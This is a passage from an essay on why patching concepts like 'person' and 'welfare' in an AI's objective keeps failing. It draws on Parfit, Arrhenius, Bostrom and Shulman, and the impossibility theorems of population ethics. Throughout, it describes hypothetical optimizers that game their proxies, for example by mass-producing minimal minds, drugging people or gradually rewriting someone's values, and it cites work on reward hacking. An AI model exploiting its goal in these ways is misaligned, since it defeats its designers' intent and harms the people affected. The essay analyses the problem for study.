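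The limit makes the AI worse at any task that involves people, and many more tasks involve people than one might expect. Arbital observes that even reading a toaster's instructions requires working out what the writer meant. Although the limit is meant to protect possible persons inside the AI, it could endanger people outside it, because the AI needs to predict how they will react to its plans to avoid harming them. The limit also does not cover a conscious memory-allocating program, since such a program needn't be a model of anyone. The approach therefore looks promising for narrow technical work, but much less so for an AI with a goal like "make people happy".

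As a further precaution, an AI could store any possible persons instead of deleting them. Someone could run them again later, but this would not undo any earlier suffering. An AI with the opposite kind of goal might exploit such storage.

### Cheap persons

Suppose an AI has a fixed amount of resources, *B*, and the goal of benefiting as many persons as possible, and that a moment of pleasure counts as a benefit. If creating a being that meets the definition of "person" takes at least *c* of those resources, the AI can benefit about *B*/*c* persons. Halving *c* doubles that number, so the AI leaves out of each person everything the definition doesn't require.

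*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons why digital minds could be cheap and numerous. A computer can copy software quickly and exactly. An owner could delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a mature new one, so some minds might live only briefly. There could also be vast numbers of tiny minds, perhaps no more complex than an insect's. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) adds the "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike AI that can divide and merge at will.

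These works discuss what digital minds could be like but not what an optimizer would do with them. The table arranges their cases, and two invented ones, into a possible sequence of patches. Each row keeps the requirements from the rows above it.

| Requirement in the definition | What the AI produces | Source of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Must be conscious | Vast numbers of tiny minds | Shulman and Bostrom |
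| Must have the abilities of a human adult | Exact copies of one adult mind | Shulman and Bostrom |
| Exact copies count once | Copies that each differ by one memory | Illustration |
| Must differ substantially from the others | Varied minds that it deletes after one second | Shulman and Bostrom, on short lives |
| Must exist for at least 50 years | Minds that run for one second and then stay paused on a disk | Illustration |
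| Must have had 50 years of experience | A mind that splits at the age of 50 into a thousand, who then lead different lives | *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* |

Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds, so a computer that could run one adult mind for 50 years could instead run 1.6 billion of them for one second each, one after another. Requiring each mind to exist for 50 years barely helps, because a paused mind needs storage but almost no computing. The last row depends on whether the 50 years that all thousand minds remember count for each of them, which the requirement doesn't specify.

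These requirements would be disastrous in a rule against harm, because the rule wouldn't protect children, who lack an adult's abilities, or anyone else under 50, who hasn't had 50 years of experience. The requirements are tolerable in the table only because the AI uses them there to count its beneficiaries, and even then they give it no reason to help anyone young.

### How many persons are there?

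Some of the cases in the table may, like borderline baldness, have no correct verdict for a patch to record.

*Quantity of experience* (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two separate experiences. Bostrom and Shulman similarly hold that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Neither claim settles how many *persons* there are, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the original. This uncertainty hardly matters for a rule against causing pain, because if an AI hurts a thousand copies and each has its own experience, there are a thousand experiences of pain, whoever they belong to. Counting exact copies as one might therefore be sensible when measuring a population but badly understate harm.

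The philosopher John Locke, whom Ward quotes, described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself "the same thinking thing in different times and places". A mind that an AI copies from an adult and deletes after a second has almost no other times to consider, but it would seem to remember a whole life. One could reasonably call it either a person who died very young or a brief episode in the life of the original. Clock time is also an unreliable measure of its life, because a mind running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would have the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes to think in that second.

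A paused mind has no experiences, but neither does a patient in a deep coma, a comparison Bostrom and Shulman also use when they argue that a human could survive as an emulation. The comparison is persuasive if someone is going to restart the mind. If nobody ever does, it is much harder to say that the disk storing it contains a living person. The data are the same in both cases, so someone who examined only the disk could not tell whether it contained one.

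*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) discusses minimal minds by imagining a series of tiny changes that turn a simple AI into a very sophisticated and apparently conscious one. Either the system is conscious throughout, it is never conscious, it becomes conscious at one exact step, or the transition has no exact step. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the first two as general answers, and they think a sudden jump is implausible because most theories base consciousness on things that come in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information is conscious if the brain makes it widely available to its other processes. They ask whether 85% of those processes would be enough.

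Integrated information theory, a rival account, always gives a whole number of conscious subjects. They regard this as a weakness, since a tiny change in structure can then greatly change the number. A supporter of the theory could reply that the number really does change abruptly.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish an *intermediate* number of subjects, such as exactly 0.3589, from an *indeterminate* one, where there is no fact about whether the number is 0 or 1. Designers patching the concept could in principle record a fraction for an intermediate number, but they would have no correct figure to record for an indeterminate one. By "subject" Schwitzgebel and Nelson mean a unified bundle of experiences at one moment, which is narrower than "person", but they expect most wider notions to have the same problem.

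Minds that merge or overlap are difficult even for ordinary institutions. The fission-fusion monster might be one individual on Monday and a thousand by Thursday, of whom 200 never rejoin the rest. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* asks how many votes it should get, and finds that many moral principles assume separate individuals. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises a similar puzzle about groups. If the population of China formed a single mind, would the population minus one person form another? An optimizer would benefit if the answer were yes, because if every group of parts counted as a mind, each added part would roughly double the number of persons. A system of 20 parts, for example, has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 groups of one or more parts.

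The concept of a person seems much clearer in everyday life. A reply under Yudkowsky's 2008 post suggests that this is because most of the possible intermediate beings don't exist. Apart from chimpanzees, infants at a certain age, people in frozen storage and a few others, nearly everything is clearly a person or clearly not. An optimizer with the right technology could create the missing intermediate beings, which would make the concept's open texture a practical problem.

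Designers might give up on determining which systems have moral status and use observable traits instead. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) does this for forecasting, because it is easier to tell which systems look like beings with moral status than which ones have it. This is reasonable for a forecast, since nobody builds systems to raise the forecaster's total. But an optimizer scored on the same traits would build systems that had those traits and very little else.

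### Parfit's cases

Philosophers discussed splitting and merging long before anyone could propose it for software. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies. As *Replication Ethics* (2017) recounts the case, both patients wake up psychologically continuous with the original person. The original can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the continuation of someone's memories, character and intentions, rather than identity. In this case, they continue in both patients.

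Parfit also described a spectrum of operations in which surgeons replace anywhere from none to all of a person's cells. Replacing all of them results in someone with a different body, memories and character. He thought it hard to believe that a few cells somewhere in the middle of the spectrum decide whether the original person survives. He argued that if someone knows exactly what the surgeons replaced, the question "Is it still the same person?" may have no further answer.

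An optimizer could exploit such a spectrum. Suppose an AI must not end any person's existence, and it would score higher if Fred had different values. Its designers forbid it to change more than 1% of Fred's original character in a month. The AI changes 1% every month, and after 100 months, just over eight years, nothing of his original character is left. The designers could limit the total change instead, but people also change a great deal as they grow up, and the concept of a person doesn't determine where the limit should be.

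The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to this method in *Real People* (1988). A thought experiment in physics changes one thing and holds the rest of the world fixed, but she argued that far too much would be different in a world where people split like amoebae. It matters how often people split and whether they can predict it, and nobody knows what marriage, property or punishment would be like there. Our intuitions about such a world are therefore weak evidence about our concept of a person. Wilkes preferred to study puzzling real cases, such as patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. *Replication Ethics* raises a more specific doubt about Parfit's surgery, since half a brain is unlikely to preserve everything about the original person.

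These objections weaken Parfit's argument about ordinary human identity, but they are less reassuring for someone who has to write patches. Copying a program doesn't require half a brain to do the work of a whole one, so the surgical doubt doesn't apply to digital minds, if there can be any. And if Wilkes is right that the concept of a person works only against a familiar background, it may not settle cases where an optimizer has changed that background. Some of the difficult cases are also real. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention the Hogan twins, whose brains overlap and who can report each other's sensations although they have different personalities.

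### Personhood as a bundle of rights and duties

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think the search for a correct verdict is a mistake. On their view, societies made the concept of a person rather than discovering it, and they remake it when they have new problems to solve. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, and the community can confer some of them without the others. The idea comes from research on property by Schlager and Ostrom, who showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it.

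Legal systems already divide up personhood in this way. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has caused, which is useful when the owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. In 2017, New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor. Nobody had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner could be liable for damage as a ship is, without having the right to vote.

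On this approach, designers can ask separately whether anyone may delete something, who pays for the damage it does and whether it votes, without asking whether it is a person. Some of these questions are much easier to patch. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, for example, that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. A thousand copies would then have one vote between them, so nobody could win an election by copying themselves, and nobody would need to decide how many persons there were. A rule against torture could still protect each copy.

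The approach is weaker where an optimizer can influence the community that makes the decision. If an AI's goal is to benefit everyone whom society treats as a person, it may find it easy to build simple programs that people become fond of, and then to campaign for society to recognize them as persons. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that companion AIs can exploit human social instincts.

A community might also withhold protection from beings that suffer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once used similar reasoning about who deserves consideration to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A pragmatist can criticize this decision for its bad consequences. But if the bad consequence is that software suffers, the pragmatist has to ask whether the software can suffer, which is very close to the question the bundle was supposed to make unnecessary.

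The bundle also offers little protection against mindcrime. Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with long-running agents, and they require a person to have some stable "address" through which others can identify it and hold it responsible. A model of Fred that exists for a thousandth of a second has no address, and no community knows it exists. To protect it, the designers would still need a test of which programs the AI may run, even if that test were for suffering rather than personhood.

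## What happens when the concept being patched is "welfare"?

A being's *welfare* is how well its life goes for that being. Even if designers knew exactly which beings were persons, they would still have to define welfare before an AI could promote it. They would also need a rule for combining the welfare of many beings into one score.

In an example from Arbital, the designers want an AI to do good. At present, doing good usually goes along with making people happy, and happy people smile, so they give the AI the goal of producing more smiles. It proposes attaching metal pins to people's lips. The designers then redefine the goal as a class of brain states that have produced smiles in the past. The AI works out the concept of pleasure and, as in the earlier story, proposes giving people heroin and then altering their brains. When the designers explain that people should experience events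 that naturally cause happiness, the AI proposes putting everyone in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film.

A goal defined over brain states also doesn't specify how large a brain has to be. *Happy Neuron Farm* (2013), a short blog post, discusses what would follow if a particular arrangement of a hundred neurons were enough to feel joy. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and uses about 400 calories a day, and a dollar buys about 3,300 calories of vegetable oil. A dollar a day would therefore feed about eight human brains or eight billion of the hundred-neuron circuits.

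The designers might respond by giving larger brains more weight. Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* gives reasons on both sides and leaves the question open. Someone could split a large brain into two individuals, which suggests that it contained more than one small brain's worth of experience. But a tiny brain might experience the activation of only a few pain neurons as the worst thing in the world.

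Weighting brains by size gives the AI no reason to prefer human-sized ones. Suppose a brain with *k* neurons counts for *k*ᵃ, and the AI has the resources for *N* neurons in total. It can build *N*/*k* brains, so its score is (*N*/*k*) × *k*ᵃ = *N* × *k*ᵃ⁻¹. If *a* is less than 1, the score is highest for the smallest brains that qualify. If *a* is greater than 1, it is highest for a single enormous brain. If *a* is exactly 1, size makes no difference. The designers could set a minimum size, and Bostrom and Shulman's view that significant consciousness requires a lot of computation is a reason to do so. But if *a* is less than 1, the AI will then build brains of exactly that size.

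### Why a simple concept seldom has the right maximum

Arbital argues that we should expect such failures if Yudkowsky is right about the complexity of value. A simple concept leaves out most of what people value, so the outcome that scores highest on it is unlikely to score well on the intended concept. Replacing it with another simple concept usually just makes a different strange outcome score highest.

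Suppose a life has five ingredients: pleasure, friendship, knowledge, freedom and achievement. An AI has ten units of resources to divide among them, and the true value of the life is the five amounts multiplied together. The best life has two units of each, for a value of 2⁵ = 32. An AI that maximizes only pleasure puts all ten units there, and the value is 0. If the designers require at least one unit of friendship, the AI puts nine units into pleasure and one into friendship, and the value is still 0. After three more patches, one for each remaining ingredient, the AI puts six units into pleasure and one into each of the others, for a value of 6. Requiring two units of each would produce the best life, but the designers would know to require that only if they already knew what the best life was.

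Multiplication matters because it makes a life worthless if any ingredient is missing. If the true value were the *sum* of the ingredients, every division of the ten units would be worth 10, and maximizing pleasure would do no harm. The argument therefore also assumes that value is *fragile*, meaning that losing one component can destroy most of the value of the rest. This is plausible for some combinations, such as friendship and knowledge of one's friend. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will reject the argument entirely, since for them the simple concept and the intended one are the same.

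### What each theory of welfare would select

Philosophers commonly divide theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. Their defenders developed them to explain what makes human lives go well, but an optimizer would apply them to everything it could build.

According to *hedonism*, only pleasure makes a life better for the person living it and only pain makes it worse. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment called the *experience machine*. Someone floats in a tank while electrodes give them the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe it is really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only have the experience of doing them. An AI that maximized pleasure would have no reason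 to let them refuse.

Hedonists can plausibly reply that people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they worry that it will break down, because others depend on them, or because they prefer the life they are used to. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the last explanation in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Many said they would rather stay. The refusals may therefore be weaker evidence about welfare than Nozick assumed.

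The experience machine at least keeps a whole human being and an apparently full life. Hedonium would produce pleasure more efficiently. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* describes it as a mind stripped down to what happy experience requires and made with as few resources as possible. The essay argues for trying to build it, and its author is about 75% confident that some form of the project is worthwhile. If hedonists are right about welfare, it is hard to see why they should object to hedonium merely because it looks nothing like a person.

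John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, held that intellectual pleasures are better than bodily ones. Designers who adopted this view as a patch would rule out a hundred neurons that feel only warmth. But the AI could look for the smallest mind capable of enjoying a proof or a symphony and run its best moment repeatedly.

Desire-satisfaction theories hold that people's lives go better when they get what they want. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* supports a similar presumption on the practical ground that people's informed and unbiased preferences are the best available reflection of what they care about. It allows exceptions when people's choices make their lives go worse by their own standards or lead to a life that is bad by any reasonable account.

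If an AI's goal is to satisfy people's desires, it may find it easier to change those desires than to satisfy the ones people already have. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug and giving them an ample supply. The person wakes each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which they can always satisfy, though the drug brings no pleasure. Parfit suggests counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the addiction. On that view the addiction doesn't make most people better off, but an AI that could implant a craving might also be able to implant the view that a life with the addiction is best.

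A desire theorist can answer that people also don't want anyone to manipulate their desires. An AI that implanted a desire would frustrate this existing desire, and would go on frustrating it even if the person later approved. This answer works only if desires that people no longer have still count. If they do, the designers have to decide whether a fifty-year-old man benefits from getting the train set he wanted when he was six.

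The reply also doesn't cover new minds, which have no earlier desires to frustrate. An AI could create billions of minds whose only desire is for seven to be a prime number. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a more sinister possibility, *engineered consent*, in which a mind's makers design it to approve of a miserable existence. They think we should try to avoid creating such a mind even though it would approve of its own creation.

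The designers could instead give no credit for creating a desire and then satisfying it, while still counting every frustrated desire as bad. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a view like this. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) quotes him as saying that it is intrinsically wrong to create people "who will have at least one unfulfilled preference". Creating minds that want seven to be prime would then earn no credit. But every ordinary human has some unfulfilled preference, and an empty world has none, so an AI that maximized this score would have a reason to bring one about.

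An *objective-list* theory names several things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and health. Such a theory can exclude some of the cases above. As Arrhenius notes, a hedonist would say that a life consisting of a few happy days is worth living, but an objective-list theorist might not. An AI that earned a point for each item would still look for the example of each that took the fewest resources to make. For example, it could make minds that know one theorem, finish one sum and exchange greetings with one other program.

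No objective-list theorist would accept that exchanging greetings amounts to friendship. Friendship takes time, depends on knowing the other person and involves many of the other goods, and the theorist never meant the list as a checklist. This seems right and may well be the best account of human welfare. But the designers still need definitions of friendship, knowledge and achievement that an optimizer can't satisfy with trivial substitutes, which is the same problem they had with welfare.

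### Adding up the welfare of different people

Suppose the designers have solved all of this and can measure each being's lifetime welfare exactly. A score of 0 means the life is neither good nor bad for the being living it. The designers still have to rank populations of different sizes. *Total utilitarianism* ranks them by the sum of their members' welfare.

Parfit showed where this can lead by comparing a series of populations. As *Was lockdown life worth living?* recounts them, population A is small and very well off. Population B has twice as many people at about two-thirds of A's level of welfare, with somewhat worse housing, more pollution and more crowded schools. Population C is twice the size of B and worse off again. The table assumes that each step doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by two-thirds, which raises total welfare by a third.

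| Step | People | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| After 12 steps | 40,960 | 0.69 | 28,412 |

Parfit called the result the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, suggests that such a life might consist of assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

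An AI with limited resources would look for the most welfare per unit of resources, which would not necessarily mean creating the largest possible population. If a life with a welfare of 90 takes 100 units of resources and a life with a welfare of 1 takes 2 units, the excellent lives yield 0.9 per unit and the poor ones 0.5, so the AI creates excellent lives. If a poor life needs only 1 unit, the poor lives yield 1 per unit and the AI switches to them.

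An obvious patch is to rank populations by *average* welfare. Ten people at 90 then beat 40,960 people at 0.69. But adding an eleventh person at 80, whose life would be excellent, lowers the average from 90 to about 89.1, so by this ranking the AI should not create that person. In a population of three people at 90, 90 and 30, painlessly killing the third raises the average from 70 to 90. The designers can block this by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, because someone who dies early stays in the calculation and usually has a lower lifetime total. Even with that patch, the AI would still avoid creating the person at 80.

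The average rule also gives strange results when everyone is suffering. Parfit imagined a hell in which nearly everyone has a terrible life, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. If ten people with welfare of −100 have ten children with welfare of −99, the average rises to −99.5, so the rule implies that they ought to have the children.

Several later proposals try to combine the advantages of the total and the average. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies average welfare by a function of population size, f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.9, f(1) = 1, f(2) = 1.9 and f(3) = 2.71. Each extra person adds less to f, so the rule works like the total for small populations and like the average for large ones. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because f(n) stays below 1/(1 − k) however large the population.

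Arrhenius tests Ng's rule on a single person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a score of 2.71 × 34, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a score of 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. Under the rule, it is therefore better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than two people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the *sadistic conclusion*.

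The philosopher Theodore Sider's version gives full weight to the best-off person and progressively less to each person below them. It ranks people with negative welfare separately, starting with the worst off. If each person gets half the weight of the person above, two people at 50 score 50 + 25 = 75. If one rises to 60 and the other falls to 35, the score rises to 60 + 17.5 = 77.5, even though total welfare has fallen and the two are no longer equal. Sider rejected the rule because it favours inequality in this way.

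*Critical-level* views, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, a person at 5 contributes −5, so a huge population of barely worthwhile lives has a very negative total. But a hundred people at 5 contribute −500, while ten people at −20 contribute only −300. On this view, adding the ten terrible lives is therefore better than adding the hundred mildly good ones, which is the sadistic conclusion again. Even adding a thousand people at −100, who contribute −110,000, is better than adding 22,001 people at 5, who contribute −110,005.

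The patch also moves the repugnant conclusion rather than removing it. Ten people at welfare 90 now score 800, while 801 people at welfare 11 score 801. An AI that needs very few resources to create lives just above the critical level will create many of them.

Another patch gives no credit for creating people. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* develops a rule that first considers the people who will exist whatever anyone decides. The rule avoids some versions of the repugnant conclusion, but it forbids creating anyone if the single best outcome for those people contains nobody new. A couple who would be slightly less happy with a child would have to remain childless, however good the child's life would be.

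### A proof that the intuitions conflict

There were early signs that a cleverer formula might not avoid all these results. *Repugnant conclusions*, by Spears and Budolfson, summarizes a 1989 proof by Ng that any plausible ranking must either imply the repugnant conclusion or violate one of two conditions. The first is that adding people with good lives doesn't make things worse. The second is that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with less welfare. Ng's own rule violates the first condition, and Sider's violates the second.

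Many philosophers were willing to say that adding good lives can make things worse, so Arrhenius dropped that condition. His theorem concerns *welfarist* rankings, which compare populations only by their members' welfare. It shows that no such ranking can meet all six of these conditions:

1. *Dominance.* If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
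2. *Addition.* If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
3. *Minimal non-extreme priority.* For some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare.
4. *No repugnant conclusion.* Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
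5. *No sadistic conclusion.* Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
6. *No anti-egalitarian conclusion.* An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare.

The proof compares five worlds. In the illustrative numbers below, 100 is very high welfare, anything from 1 to 4 is very low, and ten people are enough to satisfy conditions 3 and 4. The proof works the same way if ten billion are needed.

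| World | Who lives there | Why it is at least as good as the next world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 people at 2 | Condition 6, since world 2 is unequal and averages 1.99 |
| 2 | 20 people at 100 and 1,980 at 1 | Condition 5, since world 3 replaces the 1,980 good lives with a bad one |
| 3 | 20 people at 100 and one at −1 | Condition 3, applied to everyone except ten of the people at 100 |
| 4 | 10 people at 100 and 11 at 4 | Conditions 2, 4 and 6, as explained below |
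| 5 | 10 people at 100 and 1,990 at 3 | |

For the last comparison, the ten people at 100 on their own are at least as good as 2,000 people at 4, by condition 4. By condition 6, those 2,000 people are at least as good as world 5, which is unequal and has an average of about 3.5, so the ten people on their own are also at least as good as world 5. If world 4 were worse than world 5, it would also be worse than the ten people on their own, which would mean that adding 11 people at 4 was bad. Then, by condition 2, adding 1,990 people at 3 would be at least as bad, so world 5 could not be better than world 4.

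World 1 is therefore at least as good as world 5. This contradicts condition 1, which implies that world 5 is better because both worlds contain 2,000 people and everyone in world 5 is better off than anyone in world 1.

In the smile example, the designers could blame their failures on a definition that was still too simple, but the theorem rules out that explanation here. No ranking can satisfy all six conditions, however long the definition is and however many exceptions it contains, so the designers have to decide which condition to give up. The condition that every member of a population be better off is especially hard to abandon. According to *Reconstructing Arrhenius*, all six of Arrhenius's impossibility theorems use a version of it.

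The 2000 proof assumes that the ranking is *complete*, meaning that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone could avoid the contradiction by saying that some populations are incomparable. Arrhenius replies that a person who cares only about welfare, and who can compare different people's welfare, has no obvious reason to find excellent lives incomparable with poor ones. Incomparability would also leave an AI without guidance in those cases, so its designers would have to decide how it should choose.

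Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a further theorem that doesn't require completeness and uses weaker conditions. It assumes that a finite number of slight steps separates any two levels of welfare. One could deny this by holding that some number of excellent lives outweighs any number of mediocre ones because the two differ too much for small steps to connect them. This avoids the theorem, but it has a drawback. Adding one second of mild pain at a time can turn an excellent life into one worse than a mediocre life, so at least one of those seconds would have to make an enormous difference.

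### Utility monsters

The examples so far mostly involve too many people with too little welfare. Nozick described the reverse problem, a *utility monster* that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If a meal is worth 10 to an ordinary person and 1,000 to the monster, total welfare is highest when the monster eats every meal and everyone else starves. *Does clinical ethics need a Land Ethic?* traces both the monster and the repugnant conclusion to judging outcomes by the sum of individual welfare. Averaging doesn't help much, because a world containing only the monster would have a very high average.

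Digital minds might come close to being utility monsters. Bostrom and Shulman use *super-beneficiaries* for minds with much stronger interests than any human, and *super-patients* for minds whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status. They think such minds could have stronger moral claims than we do. They also suggest that society should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. This might prevent a utility monster from taking everyone's resources, but it doesn't change the score of a monster that someone creates anyway.

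To limit the monster's advantage, the designers might count the square root of each being's welfare, but this patch makes the repugnant conclusion easier to reach. A monster with a welfare of 10,000 would contribute only 100, while 101 people with a welfare of 1 each would contribute 101. The AI would therefore prefer 101 barely worthwhile lives to one life with about a hundred times their combined welfare.

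### Could the strange results be right?

All these patches begin when somebody judges a result to be bad, but that judgment might be wrong. Perhaps hedonium or an enormous population of modest lives really would be better, and the designers should keep the theory and give up their intuition.

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) take a position of this kind on population ethics in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* The 29 signatories, who include Ng, agree that a theory may be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agree that the difficulty of avoiding it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They do not say that the repugnant conclusion is true, and they disagree about why avoiding it is unnecessary.

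Some philosophers think the intuition against the repugnant conclusion is unreliable. People have no intuitive grasp of numbers like ten billion, and they are bad at seeing that many small benefits can add up to a large one. They may imagine themselves as members of each population and so prefer the one with the better lives. They may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition it is a good one. On this view, the impossibility theorems support the repugnant conclusion, because they show how much someone must give up to reject it.

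Zuber and colleagues add that rival theories have similar implications when there is a background population. Suppose that 1,000 people in the past had lives at −10. Adding ten people at 90 raises the average to about −9, but adding a million people at 1 raises it to almost +1. The average rule, which people often adopt to escape the repugnant conclusion, therefore favours the million barely worthwhile lives. Late in his career, Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the repugnant conclusion a mistake, because a conclusion's implausibility is not enough to defeat a strong argument for it.

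Some readers criticized the statement in a forum discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for* (2021). One agreed with every claim in it but thought that philosophers should refute views, not sign declarations about them. Another saw an appeal to authority, and a third complained that it didn't show what better work would look like. Dean Spears, the corresponding author, answered that the statement does take a substantive position, and that statements with many authors are common in fields such as climate research. The readers are right that 29 signatures are weak evidence about ethics. But the statement also summarizes reasons to distrust the intuition, and the signatures don't make those reasons any better or worse.

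The reasons apply to some of the strange results much better than to others. A person can see what is wrong with pinning someone's lips into a smile without grasping large numbers, but the repugnant conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can imagine. Hedonium is somewhere in between, because it involves very large numbers and minds quite unlike ours, but a person can also ask whether a single such mind has a good life.

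Accepting the repugnant conclusion would not be enough to rescue total utilitarianism either. Arrhenius points out in his 2011 paper that the theory also implies a *very repugnant conclusion*. It ranks a thousand people in agony at −100, together with 100,901 people at 1, above ten people at 90, because the totals are 901 and 900. Someone might accept the original conclusion and still reject this one, for instance because they give suffering more weight than happiness. The 2011 theorem replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition designed to exclude cases like this, and the conditions still contradict each other.

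Another, more practical reply is that governments may not need to decide which theory is right. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* considers whether all the rival rankings might recommend the same climate policy, and Zuber and colleagues note that the enormous populations in these examples may never be possible. Both points are reassuring about decisions that governments face now, but less so about an AI that can create new kinds of minds, because its options might include the populations on which the rankings disagree.

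## Can a finite set of patches be enough in principle?

The sequences of patches for "person" and "welfare" could each have gone on longer, but that doesn't show they would never end. Whether they end depends on what the optimizer can choose from, how much each patch covers and what counts as success.

Let Π be the option space, U(x) the proxy score of an option x, and V(x) its intended value. As before, never running the AI has value 0, so an option is acceptable if V(x) is at least 0. Each patch removes a set of options from Π, as a large enough penalty would, and the optimizer picks the remaining option with the highest U. The patches are enough if that option is acceptable, even if unacceptable ones remain.

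### When the options are finite

Suppose Π is finite, no two options have the same score, and in each round the designers remove only the current optimum, stopping when the optimum is acceptable. The number of patches they need is the number of unacceptable options that score higher than every acceptable one. In the happiness example, chores scored 10, altered brains 95, heroin 90 and cocaine 85. If all four are available from the start, three patches are enough. A bad option that scores 5 never needs a patch, because chores score higher.

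So a finite set of patches is always enough for a finite option space that contains at least one acceptable option. The number needed may still be too large to be practical. If a plan has 20 steps and 10 choices at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans. If one plan in a million is unacceptable and outscores every acceptable plan, the designers need 100 trillion patches, which would take them more than three million years at one patch per second.

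Broader patches reduce the number needed, as when one rule about vases replaces a separate rule for each colour. But a broad patch may remove acceptable options. If a rule against heroin accidentally forbids chores, which score 10, and the next acceptable option scores only 3, the designers also have to patch every bad option that scores between 3 and 10.

### When the options are continuous

Removing one option at a time doesn't work for a quantity that can vary continuously. In the earlier example, a dose *x* scored 100 − (*x* − 8)², so the best dose was 8. If the designers forbid a dose of exactly 8, a dose of 8.001 still scores 99.999999. No permitted dose is then the best, because another permitted dose is always closer to 8. A useful patch therefore has to cover a region.

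If each patch covers a region of some fixed size, a finite number of patches can cover any bounded space. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which are the independent ways in which options can differ. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and each patch covers a cell with sides of 0.2, there are five cells along each dimension, so three dimensions need 5³ = 125 patches and ten need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

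Even this count is optimistic, because it assumes that one verdict is right for everything in a cell. The opposite corners of a cell get further apart as the number of dimensions rises, from about 0.35 in three dimensions to 0.63 in ten. To keep them within 0.35 of each other in ten dimensions, the designers would need ten cells along each side, or ten billion in total.

However, the designers have to patch only the regions that the optimizer would choose. If an acceptable plan scores 90 and only 40 cells contain anything that scores higher, 40 patches are enough. A single patch can also cover millions of cells if everything on one side of a simple boundary is bad. The exponential count therefore shows a problem with patching case by case, but it doesn't prove that every set of patches has to be that large. How far below that count the designers can get depends on whether they can describe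 the intended concept's boundaries briefly.

The number of cells increases as the option space grows. Adding an eleventh dimension raises it from about 10 million to about 49 million, and some of the old verdicts may be wrong for new values of that dimension. If the option space has no upper limit, a finite number of cells may not be enough, even if the cells are large. Suppose an AI's score rises with the number of copies it makes of a mind. A patch that forbids making any number of copies from eleven to a million still allows a million and one, whereas a rule against making more than ten copies covers every higher number.

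### Ranking every policy correctly

A stricter standard requires the patched proxy never to rank two options the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues examined when this is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compared *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, sometimes at random. They call a proxy and a true reward function *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

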